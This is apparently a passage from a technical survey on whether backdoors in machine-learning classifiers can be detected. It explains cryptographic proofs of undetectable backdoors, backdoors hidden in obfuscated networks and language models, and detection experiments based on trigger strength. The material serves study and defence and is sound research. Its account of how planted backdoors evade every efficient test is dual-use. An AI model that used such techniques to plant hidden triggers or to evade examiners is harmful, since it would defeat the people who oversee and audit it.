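Comparison with clean models exposed most of the backdoors in the experiments by Jia and colleagues and by Berta and colleagues. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that some backdoors would go undetected in any comparison a computer could finish in a reasonable time, however many clean models the examiner had. The proofs depend on unproven but widely held assumptions from cryptography, and the strongest proofs cover only simple networks.

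### Undetectability as the failure of every efficient test

In Goldwasser and colleagues' example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. A dishonest company delivers an accurate classifier and keeps a secret called the backdoor key. With the key, it can slightly change any application so that the classifier reverses its decision. The change may depend on the application, so this kind of backdoor needs neither a fixed trigger nor a fixed target class.

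The definition of undetectability compares two distributions of classifiers. Let $h_n$ be a classifier from the honest training program and $\tilde h_n$ one from the attacker's program. Both vary from run to run. A test $A$ takes a classifier and returns 1 to flag it as suspicious. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies

$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde h_n)=1]-\Pr[A(h_n)=1]\right| \leq n^{-\omega(1)}.$$

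The number $n$, called the security parameter, sets the size of the problem and grows with the number of input values. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The two probabilities are the test's true positive rate and false positive rate. The bound on the right shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other fixed power of $1/n$, so the two rates must be almost equal for large $n$.

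A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one using only chosen inputs and the resulting outputs. It is white-box undetectable if this remains true when the test can also use the complete list of weights. Both definitions allow for run-to-run variation, since the backdoored model only has to pass for a result of honest training and doesn't have to resemble any particular clean model.

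### Three results and their assumptions

| Training method | What the examiner sees | Assumption | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Outputs only | One-way functions exist | The finished classifier |
| Random Fourier features | All weights and the training data | Certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers | Only the random draws |
| Random ReLU features | All weights and the training data | The planted clique problem is hard | Only the random draws |

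A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, because nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from the product. If such functions exist, an attacker can give any classifier a backdoor that is black-box undetectable, meaning that nobody without the key can find an input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree. Finding one would be as hard as forging a digital signature.

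In a simplified version of this backdoor, the probability that a given input activates it by accident is $2^{-n}$. With $n = 100$, an examiner trying a billion inputs per second for a century would have about a 2.5 in a trillion chance of finding an input that activates it. Model X-ray's maps of the original and backdoored classifiers would almost certainly be identical. This result doesn't extend to white-box tests, because someone who inspected the network itself might notice the added parts.

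The white-box results concern methods that draw the weights of a single hidden layer at random and train only what comes after that layer. The attacker runs the agreed program on the agreed data, but draws the hidden weights from a distribution that contains a secret pattern.

No efficient test can detect this, because such a test could also distinguish ordinary random numbers from ones with the secret pattern. Someone with a batch of either kind could use the numbers as hidden weights, run the normal training program and apply the test to the resulting classifier to find out which kind they had. For random Fourier features, that would also give a fast quantum solution to problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids called lattices, and much of modern cryptography relies on the difficulty of these problems. For random ReLU features, it would give a fast solution to the planted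 clique problem, which is to decide whether someone has hidden a group of mutually connected points in a random network of points and links.

### Geometric signatures that nobody can compute

This argument applies whatever the test measures, so it also covers geometric signatures. With any efficiently computable suspicion score, an examiner could train a new clean model and flag the suspect model if it scores higher than the new one, tossing a coin if they tie. If the suspect is clean, both scores come from the same distribution, so the examiner flags it half the time. If it is backdoored, the probability of flagging it is the AUROC. For an undetectable backdoor, these two probabilities must be almost equal, so the AUROC is almost exactly 0.5.

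Training more clean models doesn't help, because training a thousand of them, measuring their distances from the suspect model and looking for an outlier is still an efficient test, as long as the number of models doesn't grow too fast with $n$. The same goes for fitting a second classifier to known clean and backdoored models, as Zheng and colleagues did.

The decision boundaries may still differ greatly. The black-box theorem covers every training method, so Goldwasser and colleagues consider an ideal one that always produces a boundary far from every input. The backdoored version has a boundary close to every input, since the attacker can reverse any decision with a small change. The exact distance to the boundary would therefore separate the two kinds of classifier perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But no efficient search can find these small changes without the key, even with access to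 the weights, so searches for the nearest boundary would greatly overestimate the distance in the backdoored classifier.

Ordinary image classifiers differ from this ideal case. Paiton and colleagues found decision boundaries very close to nearly every image they tested, so even the exact distance from an image to the boundary might not reveal a backdoor.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) considers a stronger, statistical form of white-box undetectability, in which the distributions of backdoored and clean networks are so similar that even unlimited computing time wouldn't help tell them apart. Every geometric property must then have nearly the same distribution in both groups, whether or not anyone can compute it. If small changes to inputs can reverse the backdoored networks' decisions, they must also be able to reverse clean networks' decisions almost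 as often, and the attacker's only advantage would be knowing which changes work.

### How far the white-box theorems reach

The white-box theorems don't cover networks that adjust all their layers during training, as image classifiers such as ResNet-18 do. Goldwasser and colleagues call these constructions a proof of concept and leave open whether the backdoors would survive further training by gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proofs also need a known distribution of clean weights, which nobody can write down for a network that someone has already trained. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) claims to plant provably undetectable backdoors in image classifiers such as ResNet-18. The value of such a proof to an examiner depends on which networks it counts as clean.

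The ReLU result covers a particularly weak classifier. The network that Goldwasser and colleagues analyse averages its hidden units with equal weights and compares the average with a threshold, which is the only number it learns from the data. The proof assumes inputs of length 1, for which the average over many random units is about $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.40$ whatever the input is. A wide clean network of this kind can therefore hardly tell two classes apart. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that unequal weights would also work, but they only sketch the proof even for equal weights.

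The theorems' security guarantee is also asymptotic, so it describes what happens as $n$ grows and doesn't cover a network of a given size. For random Fourier features, a backdoor that changes fewer input values relies on a smaller lattice problem. If the attacker changes only about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, the lattice problem has about 55 dimensions. Lattice-based encryption uses problems with hundreds of dimensions, so a determined examiner could probably detect this backdoor.

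None of these theorems applies to the attacks used in the experiments on trained networks, such as BadNets or WaNet. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted by poisoning data probably don't meet their white-box definition, because existing methods can find statistical traces of them. An AUROC of 1.000 for BadNets is compatible with the theorems, which rule out a signature that works for every possible backdoor but not one that works for the attacks people use.

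### Obfuscated networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks of any depth and any training method, provided the trainer obfuscates the network before delivering it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. A company might obfuscate a network to protect its trade secrets or the privacy of its training data.

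The result assumes that one-way functions exist and that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. With this demanding form of obfuscation, no efficient test can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that have the same size and give the same output on every input. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Kalavasis and colleagues use this property to turn a black-box guarantee into a white-box one. For these networks, no efficiently computable property of the decision regions, the weights or the internal activity would reveal the backdoor.

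The theorem holds only if honest trainers obfuscate their networks too. Otherwise, an obfuscated network is immediately recognizable, with or without a backdoor. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes indistinguishability obfuscation as still impractical, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions purely theoretical. The theorem does not cover a bank that insists on receiving ordinary weights, although the black-box result still applies to any test that uses only the classifier's outputs.

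### The trigger as an ordinary feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, give another reason why detection can fail, unrelated to computing time. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat photographs without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained model towards "cat". But honestly collected photographs might also have included many cats in hats. Triggers can also occur naturally, without tampering. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10 models.

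Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger is just another feature. They argue from examples rather than proving a theorem, but their main point is hard to dispute. If an attacker and an honest collector produce the same dataset, training on it gives the same distribution of models, so even an examiner with unlimited computing time can't tell from a model which of them produced the data.

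The argument is much weaker if the examiner has a trusted version of the dataset. A model trained with the added hats may then differ from clean models, however natural the hats look. The consumer protection authority in Berta and colleagues' scenario had such a version.

Every detector therefore makes some assumption. *Neural Cleanse*, for example, assumes a small trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let $g(k)$ be the average output on images with a feature when $k$ of the training images have it. The output here is the margin, roughly the lead of the score for an image's given label over the other scores. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more such image:

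$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k).$$

If adding a 251st stamped image to the training set raises the average margin on stamped images from 2.00 to 2.02, the trigger's strength at 250 is 0.02. The assumption is that, at a chosen $k$, the trigger is stronger by some minimum amount than any other feature that occurs in the same number of images.

Khaddaj and colleagues stamped a small red square on 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, relabeled them all as one class, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. A random half contains about 250 of the 500 stamped images, with a standard deviation of about 11. Roughly 3,600 of the models should have had exactly 250, and about half of those would have left out any given image. Averaging over about 1,800 models cancels most of the run-to-run variation. The margin on stamped images rose steadily with the number of stamped images in training, while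 the margin on ordinary images stayed the same.

Khaddaj and colleagues then tested eight attacks on ResNet-9, with 100,000 models for each. The AUROCs below measure how well a score separates poisoned from clean training images, not backdoored from clean models. For the first, they used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to check the assumption. The second is for an algorithm that searches, without this knowledge, for groups of training images that strongly raise the margins on one another.

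| Labels of the poisoned images | Poisoning rate | AUROC, poisoned images known | AUROC, search algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | 1.5% | 0.999 | 0.943 |
| Changed | 5% | 0.609 | 0.923 |
| Changed | 1.5% | 0.980 | 0.744 |
| Changed | 5% | 0.977 | 0.802 |
| Correct, images adversarially altered | 1.5% | 0.999 | 0.934 |
| Correct, images adversarially altered | 5% | 0.999 | 0.932 |
| Correct | 5% | 0.970 | 0.911 |
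| Correct | 10% | 0.983 | 0.955 |

In the second row, the assumption failed because the backdoor was too easy to learn. Half of the dataset contained about 1,250 poisoned images, and adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on random 30% subsets, with about 750 poisoned images each, the AUROC rose from 0.609 to 0.993. The search result of 0.923 also comes from these smaller subsets. A trigger's measured strength thus depends on the subset size, and an examiner who doesn't know the poisoning rate may have to try several sizes.

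Removing the highest-scoring 10% of images (20% for the attack in the second row) and retraining made the backdoors ineffective. The new models correctly classified between 83.1% and 85.1% of triggered images, nearly the same share as for ordinary images.

The method needs the training data, so it can't help a client who receives only a finished model. It could also flag a natural feature that is stronger than the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that such a feature would make an even better trigger, so there is no reason to remove the attacker's trigger instead. This is a good answer for someone who wants a safe model, but it doesn't help a client find out whether the trainer planted a backdoor.

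### Altered randomness and replicated training

Sahabandu, Rajabi and colleagues (2022) report in *Game of Trojans* that an attacker can optimise a backdoored model so that its outputs closely match those of clean models. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can also plant a backdoor just by choosing the order in which training uses unaltered data. They maintain that the resulting model updates would still be outliers among updates from randomly ordered data, but they neither test nor prove this. None of the eight attacks in their main experiment worked this way.

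Their claim is compatible with the white-box theorems. In both cases the attacker changes only random choices, but the theorems, in which no efficient test succeeds, concern the random weights of a hidden layer that training never changes, not the order of the data. In replicated training, the client can prevent the attacker from tampering with the starting weights by choosing them. Goldwasser and colleagues recommend the same kind of protection. The client could supply the random numbers, or several servers could generate them jointly, which keeps them random if at least one server is honest.

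"Outlier" can also mean two things. If Jia and colleagues mean only that the altered updates have a different distribution, the theorems don't contradict them, because the tampered hidden weights in the random-feature networks have a different distribution too. If they mean that a client could detect the difference, they need a further argument. They reason that a client who knows the distribution of honest updates needs only a statistical test to detect altered ones. The theorems show that this doesn't follow in general, since an examiner can know exactly how honest training works and still have no efficient test.

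The two results are compatible. The theorems refute a general argument for replicated training, but replicated training still worked against the eight attacks tested. Experiments have yet to settle whether backdoors planted through data order would stand out in the same way.

A client could avoid the question by prescribing the data order as well as the starting weights. Honest servers' results would then differ only because of hardware rounding, so a server that used another order would be easier to notice. The stretches of training would still have to be short, because rounding differences grow during training.
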